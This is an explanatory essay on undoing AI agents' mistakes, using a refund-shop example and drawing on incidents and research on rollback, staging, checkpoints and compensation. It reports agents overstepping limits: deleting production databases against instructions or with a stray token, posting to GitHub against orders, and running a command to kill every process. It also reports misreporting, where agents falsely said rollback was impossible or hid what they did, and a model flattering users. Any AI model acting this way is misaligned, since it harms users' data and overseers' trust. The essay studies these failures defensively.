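In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The document is a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

Knight was preparing its order-routing program for a new scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. From 27 July it installed the new code in stages on eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked. The new code reused a flag (a marker on an order) that had once switched on a feature called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code in place. In 2005 the firm moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, without retesting the feature.

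On 1 August the scheme opened, and orders arrived with the flag set. Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the check that should have stopped it no longer worked. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, at about 1,500 a second.

While the system was still trading, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Returning to the old code was unsafe because incoming orders still carried the flag, which started Power Peg on those servers too. A shop could make a similar mistake if its new agent marked an order "approved" when the customer had accepted a replacement, but its old agent read "approved" to mean that staff had approved a refund. After a rollback, the old agent would refund every order the new agent had marked.

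Releasing in stages hadn't helped, because the servers received no orders for the scheme until it opened. An internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff didn't act on them. One account had a $2 million limit that wasn't connected to anything that could stop trading.

The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting works even when nobody understands the fault, whereas a rollback relies on a guess about its cause. So the shop should suspend the agent's payments before deciding which version to restore.

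### When the new version is a whole model

Companies that develop models face the same problem with far more users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that led GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours, partly to keep the service stable.

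OpenAI had first tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. The comparison relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which can reward flattery because people often like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the numbers. It now lets concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good. OpenAI also suspects that the flattery came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, which is a reason to test the complete version.

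Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) notes that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and that one user reported that it had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. Restoring the old model did not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that works alone for very long periods. During limited use, the model did things that the company's existing tests had not revealed. In one case its instructions were to post results only to Slack, but it also published them on GitHub. OpenAI paused its employees' access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the entire run and can pause it.

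Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. One of these was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out. It might have been rated more severe if judged by what the model attempted. In July OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed. OpenAI gave no figures for either result, and nobody outside the company has checked either one.

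CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had chosen not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. There was therefore no public release to roll back. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the reasons: the model was less prone to laziness than its predecessor, but it was not always honest about what it had done and continued tasks without asking permission. The decision resembles the rule in two-phase commitment that improvement on one measure can't make up for a loss on a protected one. Stopping before release is also much less disruptive than withdrawing a model, because no customer has built anything on it yet.

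OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after it held back GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

OpenAI was less strict with a smaller model. On 29 October it updated GPT-6 Luna, which serves ChatGPT's free users, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae, OpenAI's own report shows that the updated model made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures, and that its score on a set of difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. It still made fewer factual errors than the August model. A rule based on factual accuracy would therefore have blocked the update if it used the October version as the reference, but would have allowed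 it if it used the August model.

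## Undoing an agent's changes to files, data and memory

Restoring last week's version of the refund agent doesn't repair the files and records that this week's version changed. To repair them, the shop needs a copy that it made before the agent acted.

### One faulty command

Suppose the agent keeps customers' photographs of damaged goods in a folder and runs a script every evening to delete duplicates. Somebody edits the script carelessly, and that evening it deletes the only photographs for 40 open complaints along with 300 duplicates, then reports success.

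A snapshot is a saved state that the shop can restore later. If the harness takes one before the command runs, the script still deletes the real files, but the harness can put the folder back as it was once somebody notices. Until then, staff who open one of the 40 complaints will find no photograph.

Staging keeps the agent's changes separate from the real data until someone accepts them. After the script runs, the agent sees a folder without the 340 photographs, but the real folder still contains all of them. A person reviews the list of changes and either commits them, which applies them to the real folder, or aborts, which discards them. A reviewer who notices the 40 open complaints can abort, leaving nothing to repair. If the reviewer commits without reading the list, only a snapshot or backup of the real folder can restore the photographs.

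Staging also hides the agent's good changes from everyone else until they are committed. This hardly matters for an evening clean-up, but it would be awkward for order records, because a colleague who takes the customer's call five minutes later needs to see the refund. The shop could stage the clean-up and, for order records, save each old entry before the agent changes it.

The two methods also work together. If the harness takes a snapshot of the staged files after every command, the agent can undo only the clean-up and keep the rest of the evening's work.

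### Public reports of lost files

Coding agents run commands like this on programmers' own computers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the operating-systems conference SOSP, collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. "YOLO mode" means letting an agent run without asking permission. Most reports came from GitHub issues, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a US database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

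In 83 of the reports, someone described a weakness but showed no actual harm. The other 207 are 158 incidents with confirmed harm and 49 demonstrated attacks. The shares below cover those 207, excluding any reports where the answer is unknown.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How did the agent react? | It carried on as if nothing had happened (68%), recognised the harm and apologised (21%), or made false claims about what had happened (11%) |
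| When did the user notice? | Immediately (83%), later (10%), or not at all (8%) |
| Could the user recover the data? | Easily (31%), with substantial effort (29%), only in part (17%), or not at all (23%) |

The last two groups make up the 40% that Zhong and colleagues count as unrecoverable. An agent's own report is a poor way to find out about damage. In one case, the agent reported no problems just after erasing a file.

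These figures don't show how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions produced the 290 reports. Claude Code accounts for 97 of them and GitHub Copilot for 28, but the difference could just reflect how many people use each tool and where they report problems. If one tool had 100 reports from 10 million sessions and another had 30 from 1 million, the second would have three times as many reports per session.

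The shares within the reports may be skewed too. Someone who recovers a file quickly has little reason to write about it, so the 40% probably overstates permanent loss among all incidents. Users can't report damage they never notice, so the true share of unnoticed harm could be much higher than the 8% in the table, which comes from cases that security researchers found.

Harness failures contributed to 218 of the 290 reports and model mistakes to 168, and many reports involved both. One common failure is a filter that checks the text of a command instead of its effect. A filter that blocks "rm", the usual command for deleting files, doesn't stop a Python program from deleting the same files. It also wouldn't stop the shop's clean-up script, which ran without trouble the night before.

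### A filesystem that stages everything

Programmers usually rely on Git, a version control system, to get old files back. Git doesn't cover files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, and 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which the agent can delete.

Zhong and colleagues therefore built YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between the agent and the entire ordinary disk. It keeps a table of every path the agent has changed, which shows whether the path's current contents are in a separate store of changed files, elsewhere on the real disk, or nowhere. It also records every change to the table in a journal. When the clean-up script deletes 340 photographs, the table gets 340 entries marked "nowhere", and the real photographs stay where they are.

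After each command, YoloFS puts a marker in the journal, which serves as the snapshot, and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If the list looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier marker, and YoloFS rebuilds the table from the journal. It keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can inspect them and the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake. Only the user can commit or abort. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS also lets the user decide which files the agent may open.

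To test this, the researchers gave agents 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a code formatter also deleted documentation. In some projects the agent could read the script beforehand, and in others the damage came from a compiled program. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, the same agent noticed the damage and reversed it in 8 tasks, although nobody had told it to look for damage.

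In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. YoloFS had only staged the changes, so the real files were still safe in all 11 tasks, but in these three the outcome would depend on the person who reviews the list. The experiment didn't test whether people would catch what the agent had missed. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the lists were short. A reviewer would find it much harder to spot 40 wrong deletions among 340.

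The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS reduced the number of times the user had to respond from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, mostly because it doesn't prompt the user about changes inside the project. OpenAI's Codex did just as well without YoloFS, completing 100% of the tasks with 0.4 responses per task. It runs commands in a sandbox first and prompts the user only when a command needs to run outside it.

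The count for YoloFS includes permission requests but not the review before a commit. Reviewing ten tasks together would add 0.1 responses per task. Reviewing each task separately would bring the total to 1.4 responses per task, more than with Claude Code alone. Fewer interruptions are still valuable, since frequent requests lead people to approve everything.

### Rewinding the conversation and the files together

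A mistake can damage an agent's context as well as its files. The context holds the conversation, the tool results and the conclusions the agent has drawn from them.

If the shop rewinds only the conversation to before the clean-up, the context no longer shows that the script ran, but the photographs are still missing. The agent may conclude that those 40 customers never sent any and refuse their claims. If the shop restores only the folder, the photographs are back, but the context still contains a successful clean-up and perhaps a remark that 40 complaints lack evidence. The agent may act on that remark without checking the folder again.

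Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system that restores both to the same point. Before each decision $t$, it saves a checkpoint

$$d_t = (c_t, s_t),$$

where $c_t$ is the agent's context and $s_t$ is the state of its working folder. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it asks for a list of checkpoints, chooses one and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores the context and the folder, adds the note to the context and lets the agent continue. It reads the earlier tool results from a log and doesn't run the commands again, so going back doesn't repeat their side effects.

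The note is necessary because a full restoration would also erase what the agent learned from its mistake. With the same context and files as before, the agent is likely to repeat the mistake.

To test the system, the researchers built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each. Whenever the agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements in order and describes the first one that fails. A run ends in failure when the same requirement fails five times in a row. The table gives the share of tasks that two models completed, averaged over three runs.

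| After a failed check | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Continue, while a second model blocks actions it judges unsafe | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Reset everything and restart with notes on the failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Rewind to a chosen checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Only the difference between rewinding and restarting with GPT-5.4 mini could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). The second model was small, and the system blocked an action whenever that model failed to give a usable answer, so the poor result for blocking doesn't count against prevention in general.

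The researchers then tested GPT-5.4 with one part of the system removed at a time. When they restored the context but not the files, success fell from 87.8% to 43.9%, well below the 62.2% for an agent that never rewound. Restoring the files but not the context gave 65.9%, little better than never rewinding. Without the note, success was 51.2%. They ran the model at temperature zero, which makes its choices nearly repeatable, so the note may have mattered more than it would with more random choices.

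One of the tasks shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. The agent had to repair a library that reads astronomical images, then catalogue a set of images without changing six deliberately broken test files. It repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. An agent that continued from there made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted got the originals back but lost the repaired library each time, and it still hadn't finished after 26 restarts. The agent that could rewind went back to just before the catalogue program ran, kept its repairs, used the right setting and met all ten requirements.

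MettleBench suits this kind of system because its tasks include many operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, and its checker alerts the agent when something is wrong. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their system depends on such outside checks. In the shop, no check would alert the agent to a missing photograph. The advantage was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark from another group. Rewinding completed 83.1% of the 89 tasks and continuing completed 78.7%, a difference of four tasks.

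AgentRewind restores only the working folder, and it skips some files there, such as those that hold passwords. It can't reverse a network request. The refund agent could pay twice if it rewinds to a point before a payment, just as it could when starting fresh after a version rollback. The note should list every payment and email from the abandoned attempt, and the harness should check the payment provider's records before it sends another payment.

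### Undoing repairs that make a service worse

In those experiments, the agent decided when to go back. A program can decide instead if it can measure whether things have got worse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to agents that repair cloud services. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it, a third tries a repair, and a fourth undoes the repair if it doesn't help.

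The system measures the severity of a state $s$ as

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of active alerts, $|V|$ the number of broken service guarantees and $|L|$ the number of unhealthy machines, each with a positive weight. A total outage has infinite severity. The system records the state before a repair, $s_{\text{pre}}$, and runs the whole repair. It keeps the result, $s_{\text{post}}$, only if the service is still up and

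$$\mu(s_{\text{post}}) \le \mu(s_{\text{pre}}).$$

If a repair leaves the severity higher than it was at the start, the system undoes the repair. Chen and colleagues call this rule "transactional no-regression". The system compares the two levels at the end because good repairs often make things worse for a while. In one of their examples, moving work off a machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, so the system keeps the repair. In another, a faulty software update raises the severity from 15 to 30, so the system undoes the update and the severity returns to 15.

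If every repair either leaves the severity no higher than before or disappears completely, the severity after any number of repairs can't exceed the level at the start. This guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- Only one agent changes the system at a time.
- Undo restores the earlier state exactly.
- A repair has a limited number of commands, 20 in their implementation.

To make exact undo plausible, the harness refuses any command that has no matching undo or replaces it with one that does, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Before each change, it saves the affected component's old state on a stack, which the undo agent works through from newest to oldest.

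With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems on the benchmark AIOpsLab, while the best of the other agents solved 6. When Chen and colleagues allowed only one attempt at each problem, STRATUS solved 2. When they allowed more attempts but no undo, each attempt started from the state the last one had left, and STRATUS solved 3. Undo therefore accounted for most of the gain, although 13 problems is a small sample. The extra attempts also made STRATUS slower and more expensive, at an average of about 14 minutes and $0.88 per problem, compared with under 4 minutes and $0.21 for the next best agent.

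On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved half of 18 problems, while the benchmark's own agent solved 9.2%. But in eight problems STRATUS relied on a quirk of the benchmark, where restarting a failed component removed the artificial fault. The researchers point out that a restart wouldn't fix a wrong setting or a broken disk.

The guarantee covers only what the formula measures. If the shop defined severity as the number of order records that disagree with the payment provider's records, an agent could lower it by deleting those orders. The temporary rise in severity is hidden from the other agents, but it still affects customers until the undo finishes. The guarantee also has little track record in practice. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research in the field, lists undoable actions among the practices for reliable agents, but finds that the evidence for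 these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### False records in an agent's memory

Some agents keep notes from one task to the next. Suppose a customer writes that a manager promised her a late refund for a kettle, and the refund agent saves the note "late refunds are allowed for kettles". The promise was an exception, or perhaps the customer invented it. A month later, a manager deletes the note, but the refunds that relied on it remain, and so does a weekly summary in which the agent repeated the claim.

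In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to this kind of lasting memory. They found 269 that dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27, or 6%, that dealt with any form of rollback, which they call "the rarest capability". Those 27 cover three different problems: correcting a stored fact, reversing a half-finished task, and undoing an effect outside the system, such as a payment. Work on the last problem is rarer still. The survey covers a selection of research, so commercial products may do better or worse.

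A full repair requires tracing the record to the decisions it influenced. Ding and colleagues propose that each record include its source, the permission behind it, the tasks it may be used for and a link to the actions that used it. They note that most memory systems explicitly represent only the content. The link must be recorded when the agent acts, because nobody can reliably work out a month later which records were in its context.

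With such a trace, the shop could repair the damage in five steps:

1. Withdraw the note so that the agent can no longer retrieve it.
2. Correct everything derived from it, including summaries, search indexes and saved prompts.
3. List the decisions that had the note in their context.
4. Replay those decisions without the note to see which ones change.
5. Have staff deal with the refunds that should not have gone out.

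If the agent handled 100 complaints a day for a month and retrieved the false note for 60 of them, the trace reduces the number of complaints to check from 3,000 to 60. The replay is still necessary because the agent might have made the same decisions without the note. Perhaps 48 of the 60 customers were within the deadline anyway, which leaves 12 wrong refunds. The trace should also cover any notes the agent wrote while the false one was in its context, since these can spread the error.

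Restoring a month-old snapshot of the whole memory would be simpler, but it would also remove every correct note added since then. Some memory systems let unused notes fade, but this doesn't repair the memory, because the right question can still retrieve a faded note. Correction is hardest when an agent learns by adjusting the model's weights. Ding and colleagues note that nobody can delete a fact from weights the way one deletes a row from a table.

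Stopping a false record early takes less work than removing it later. Ding and colleagues suggest holding new records in quarantine until a check confirms their source and permission. The shop could quarantine any note that changes how the agent reads the returns policy and let through harmless notes, such as a customer's preferred name.

### Storage, other people's edits and late discovery

The storage space needed to save old states depends mainly on how much each copy contains. STRATUS saves only the components that a command changes. YoloFS copies a whole file when the agent first opens it for changes, and again when it changes the file after a later snapshot. If the agent changes a 2 GB database file in 50 separate commands, the copies could take up 100 GB. The delay is small for ordinary programming work. In a test on the Linux kernel's code, YoloFS ran about as fast as the normal filesystem,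 apart from 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

Rollback is harder when other people have also edited the data. If the shop takes a snapshot at nine o'clock and restores the whole order database at three, it loses six hours of its staff's work. Zhong and colleagues make the same objection to rolling back a whole filesystem. Undoing only the agent's changes is better, but it can still erase someone else's edit to the same record. If the agent changes a customer's address at ten and an employee adds a phone number at eleven, restoring the old record removes the phone number too.

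The harness can guard against this by comparing the record with the version the agent left behind. If they match, nobody has changed the record since, and the harness can restore the earlier version. If they differ, it should restore only the fields that the agent changed, or ask a person. Staging needs a similar check before a commit, because an employee may have edited the real file while the agent worked on its staged copy. YoloFS replaces the real file with the staged one and leaves such conflicts to other tools. STRATUS avoids conflicts between its own agents by letting only one of them make changes at a time. The shop can't do the same with its order records during business hours, when staff need to edit them too.

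Errors discovered late are the hardest to undo. Staging protects the real data only until the commit, and the severity check in STRATUS runs right after the repair. Neither would catch a fault like the network update in Microsoft's cloud that began to crash machines a day or more after installation. The shop should therefore keep old states for at least as long as it usually takes to discover a mistake. If customers take up to two weeks to complain, snapshots that expire after three days will often be gone when the shop needs them.

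Even if a snapshot still exists, it restores only the data. If a week passes before anyone misses the 40 photographs, the agent may already have refused those claims for lack of evidence, and restoring the photographs doesn't reopen the claims. To find the affected claims, the shop needs a record of which decisions relied on the folder while the photographs were missing, just as it needed one for the false note.

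## Effects outside the system that cannot be rolled back

The shop can restore deleted photographs from a snapshot because it controls the disk they were on, but it cannot roll back changes to a customer's bank account or inbox this way. Computer scientists encountered this limit long before AI agents, while working on programs that restart from a saved state after a crash.

### The output commit problem

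*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues) describes systems that periodically save their state and return to a saved state after a crash. This works inside the system because all the parts can go back together, but it can't reverse effects on the outside world. A printer can't unprint a character, and a cash machine can't recover the money it has dispensed. If the cash machine's computer restarts from a state saved before a withdrawal, its records won't show the withdrawal, even though the customer has the cash.

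Before a system releases an output that it cannot take back, it must make sure that it could recover the state from which it sent that output. Researchers call this the output commit problem. The system can save its whole state before each output, which adds a lot of overhead if outputs are frequent. It can instead log every unpredictable event since the last save, such as an incoming message, and replay those events in the same order after a crash. Both methods delay the output until the saved state or the log is safely on disk.

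In the refund agent's case, the harness would save the complaint, the agent's context and the exact payment request before sending the request. If a crash came before the provider's reply, the saved record would show that a payment might have been sent, but not whether it went through. The harness should then check with the provider before doing anything else.

This keeps the shop's records consistent with what it has sent. It doesn't help when the payment itself was a mistake.

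### Compensating actions

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, were trying to solve a problem with slow database transactions. A transaction normally holds on to the records it uses until it finishes, so one that takes hours can keep many other users waiting. They proposed splitting it into short transactions $T_1, \dots, T_n$ that take effect one at a time. Each $T_i$ has a compensating transaction $C_i$ that amends its effects. Either the whole sequence completes, or the system stops after some step $j$ and compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

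$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_2, C_1.$$

A transaction might make several airline reservations and cancel them if it can't finish. Other people can use the database in the meantime, so someone may see a full flight and book a different one. Cancelling the reservations doesn't change that person's booking.

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) explains that compensating for an action leaves in place the later work that relied on it. Compensation guarantees only a consistent state, which may differ from the state that would exist if the action had never happened. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site on connecting business software, gives the example of a reversed bank payment, which leaves two transfers on record.

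Suppose two customers named Ana Silva have each bought a $40 kettle, and one complains that hers is cracked. The agent finds the other customer's order, refunds that customer, marks the order as refunded and emails her. An hour later, the customer who complained asks about her refund, and an employee discovers the mistake.

| What the agent did | Compensation | What remains changed |
|---|---|---|
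| Paid $40 to the wrong customer | Cancel the payment if it hasn't settled, or ask her to return the money | Two transfers on her statement, or a $40 loss if she refuses |
| Marked her order as refunded | Restore the saved entry and note the mistake | Anything that staff or other programs did because of the false entry |
| Emailed her about the refund | Send a correction | She has read the first email, which may have revealed details of someone else's complaint |

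The customer with the cracked kettle still needs her refund.

The shop should try to stop the payment first and then send one email that explains everything, even though strict reverse order would put the correction first and the money last. The provider may allow cancellation for only a few hours, and the shop can't tell the customer whether she has to return anything until it knows if the cancellation worked.

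Compensations can fail too. If the provider's service is down when the harness tries to cancel, it has to try again later. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* therefore advises developers to make each compensating step safe to repeat. It also warns that the system mustn't lose the information it needs for compensation. Besides the old order entry, the harness should save the payment's number as soon as the provider issues one.

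Some failures are permanent. The customer may have spent the $40 and refuse to pay it back, making further attempts to recover it pointless. The software architecture resource collection arc42 recommends alerting a person when this happens. Somebody at the shop can then decide to write off the money.

arc42 also warns about steps that seem to have failed but succeed late. Suppose the payment request gets no reply for a minute. The harness tries to cancel, the provider finds no payment to cancel, and then the delayed payment goes through. The harness should keep checking until the provider reports a final status.

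Often it's better to finish the job than to reverse it. If the refund was correct and only the email failed, the shop should resend the email rather than reverse the refund. This suggests that the agent should run every check that could reveal a mistake before the payment, and leave for afterwards only steps that the harness can repeat until they succeed. A failure in a later step then rarely forces the shop to ask for the money back, but the shop does have to make sure that repeating a step doesn't repeat its effects.

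### Why an agent may pay twice

Payment services can guard against duplicate payments with request identifiers. The program attaches a unique identifier to each payment, and if the same identifier arrives again, the service returns the earlier result instead of paying again. This works well for an ordinary program that saves the identifier and resends it after a crash, but a language model that writes its own requests may write a different identifier when it retries, and the service would then treat the retry as a new payment.

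*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can duplicate a bank transfer. The agent, Claude Code running on the model Qwen3-32B, used a simulated bank that rejects repeated transfer identifiers, and it generated the identifiers itself. In each of 10 trials, the agent made a transfer and was then restored to a checkpoint from just before it. Each time, the agent made the transfer again with a new identifier, and the bank accepted it. Another 10 trials without a restore produced no duplicates.

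With only 10 trials, the true rate of duplicates after such a restore could be as low as 74% (the value of $p$ for which $p^{10} = 0.05$). That would still be far too high for a payment system. But the experiment used one model, and the checkpoint was in the worst possible place. The experiment also doesn't show how often deployed agents restart between a payment and the next checkpoint.

Setting the model's temperature to zero wouldn't reliably prevent the problem, because rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text from one run to the next. Older recovery methods offer a partial solution if the system logs every unpredictable event, which for an agent includes every model output. A harness that had logged the payment request could send exactly the same request again after a crash. However, people often rewind an agent because they want it to do something different, and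 replaying its old outputs would prevent that.

Zheng and colleagues also looked at 12 agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents. They found user reports of problems with side effects in all of them, including duplicate emails and duplicate charges to customers. None of the frameworks ensures that a tool call takes effect exactly once. The reports don't show how common these failures are.

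Zheng and colleagues propose a layer between the agent and its tools that logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. If the new call means the same thing as a logged one, the layer returns the old result without repeating the action. If it differs in substance, for example in the recipient, the layer blocks it until the operator or agent explicitly starts a separate branch. Zheng and colleagues had not implemented the layer when they wrote the paper, so there is no evidence about how often the second model would be wrong. Some cases seem hard, such as a customer who is owed two $40 refunds for two cracked kettles, because the second request looks just like a duplicate of the first.

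The shop can avoid most of this by having the harness create the identifier from facts in its own database, such as "order 1042, first kettle, refund". The harness saves the identifier before the first attempt and reuses it for every later one. The identifier then stays the same even if the agent describes the kettle as cracked in one attempt and broken in the next, or if the customer complains twice about the same kettle. It should not include the amount, because otherwise a second attempt to pay $38 instead of $40 would count as a new payment. If the amount changes between attempts, the harness should hold the request for staff.

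This takes some programming, and the shop has to decide in advance what counts as the same request. If a second payment for the same kettle is legitimate, perhaps because the first left out the postage, a person has to give it a new identifier. The shop should also keep its own list of identifiers, because the provider may discard old ones and the email service may not check for duplicates.

### Two deleted databases

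In two well-known incidents, an agent deleted a live database, and its users had reason to believe for a while that the loss was permanent.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using the coding agent of Replit, an online programming platform, to build an app for SaaStr, his community for people who run software companies. According to SaaStr, after nine days of work the agent deleted the production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The app used one database for both development and live data, so the agent had direct access to the live records.

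The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked. The Stack and LatestLY reproduce his posts about the deletion and the successful rollback, both dated 18 July, so the data was probably missing for a day or so at most. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it "manually", which presumably means he started the rollback himself.

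SaaStr calls the agent's answer a lie, but missing information would explain it equally well. TechTarget reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent lacked access to the proper internal documents. Replit's documentation already described rollbacks that included database changes. Either way, an agent's claim about whether data can be recovered does not replace an attempt to recover it.

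Within 72 hours, Replit announced automatic separation of development and production databases, a simpler restore function, agent access to its documentation, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze on code changes. Replit's agent sessions currently connect to the development database. Replit's *Data recovery* says that customers can restore a production database to any moment in the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan. Restoring the database and rolling back the app's code are separate steps, so a customer may have to do both.

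The second incident took longer to resolve. PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, kept its data with the hosting company Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a login failed. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token from an unrelated file to send Railway a single request, which deleted the production database and the backups stored with it.

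Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could delete data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to the whole account. Railway also offers tokens limited to one project or environment, but he concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to the test environment would probably have prevented the deletion.

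PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the missing data.

Crane announced on Monday 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, in a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The recovery therefore took about three days. The 30 hours mentioned in some reports, such as 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, is how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote his account of the deletion.

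Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not the customer has set up backups. The agent's request had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, but requests sent directly by programs took effect at once. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that the same delay now applies to both. Railway also delays the deletion of backups and is reviewing how customers choose a token's level of access.

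Both companies got their data back from copies the agent hadn't deleted. SaaStr could start the restore itself, but PocketOS didn't know the copies existed and had to wait for its provider. Neither incident shows how often such recoveries succeed, and many users in Zhong and colleagues' collection of public reports never got all their data back.

### Precautions and their costs

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes of the deletion, so a 48-hour delay would have been more than enough. The refund shop could similarly hold emails for 10 minutes and payments until the evening. If an employee noticed the mix-up between the two Ana Silvas at two o'clock, the shop could cancel the payment before any money moved. But every customer would wait longer, and some would write to ask where their refund is. Delayed deletion also takes up storage and keeps personal data for two days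 after a customer has asked the shop to erase it.

A delay is useful only if someone is likely to notice the mistake before the delay ends. If customers take two weeks to complain, their complaints will come too late to stop payments that go out the same evening, so it makes sense to schedule the staff's check of the day's refunds just before then. The harness can hold the largest payments until a person approves them, instead of releasing them at a fixed time.

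Caps limit the damage from mistakes that nobody notices in time. A cap of $200 on each refund isn't enough, because an agent stuck in a loop could send hundreds of smaller ones. If the shop normally refunds about $4,000 a day, a daily cap of $6,000 would limit the loss from one bad day. It would also delay genuine refunds if a faulty batch of kettles led 200 customers to claim $40 each. A less disruptive rule is to cap total refunds on an order at what the customer paid. This stops a second full refund even if the request identifier fails, and it blocks only the occasional goodwill payment, which staff can make themselves.

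Caps protect much less against small mistakes that look like ordinary work. A cap on deletions low enough to save the 40 photographs from the faulty clean-up script would probably also have stopped many normal clean-ups.

The PocketOS case is a strong reason to keep backups where the agent's credentials can't reach them. The shop could copy its database every night to a separate account, using a program that can add copies but not delete or overwrite them. The keys to that account shouldn't be on any machine where the agent can read files. The shop should also search those machines for forgotten tokens, since the token Cursor used in the PocketOS case was in a file unrelated to its task.

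Keeping copies in a second account adds another storage bill and usually makes a restore slower. When a customer asks the shop to erase her data, the shop has to deal with the copies too. Nightly copies leave a gap of up to a day, which the shop would have to fill from its emails and the payment provider's records, much as Crane did for three months of bookings. More frequent copies shorten the gap but cost more. At least two people should be able to open the account, or a restore might have to wait until someone returns from holiday.

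The shop won't know whether it can recover its data until it tries. A rehearsal shows how old the recovered data is and how long recovery takes. It would have shown PocketOS that its usual backups were in the same place as the data and that the next best copy was months old. SaaStr would have known that the rollback worked before the agent claimed it didn't. The shop should restore into a separate copy of its system, because practising on the live database would erase the latest orders. It should then check that specific recent orders are there, since a restore can finish without an error and still leave out a table.

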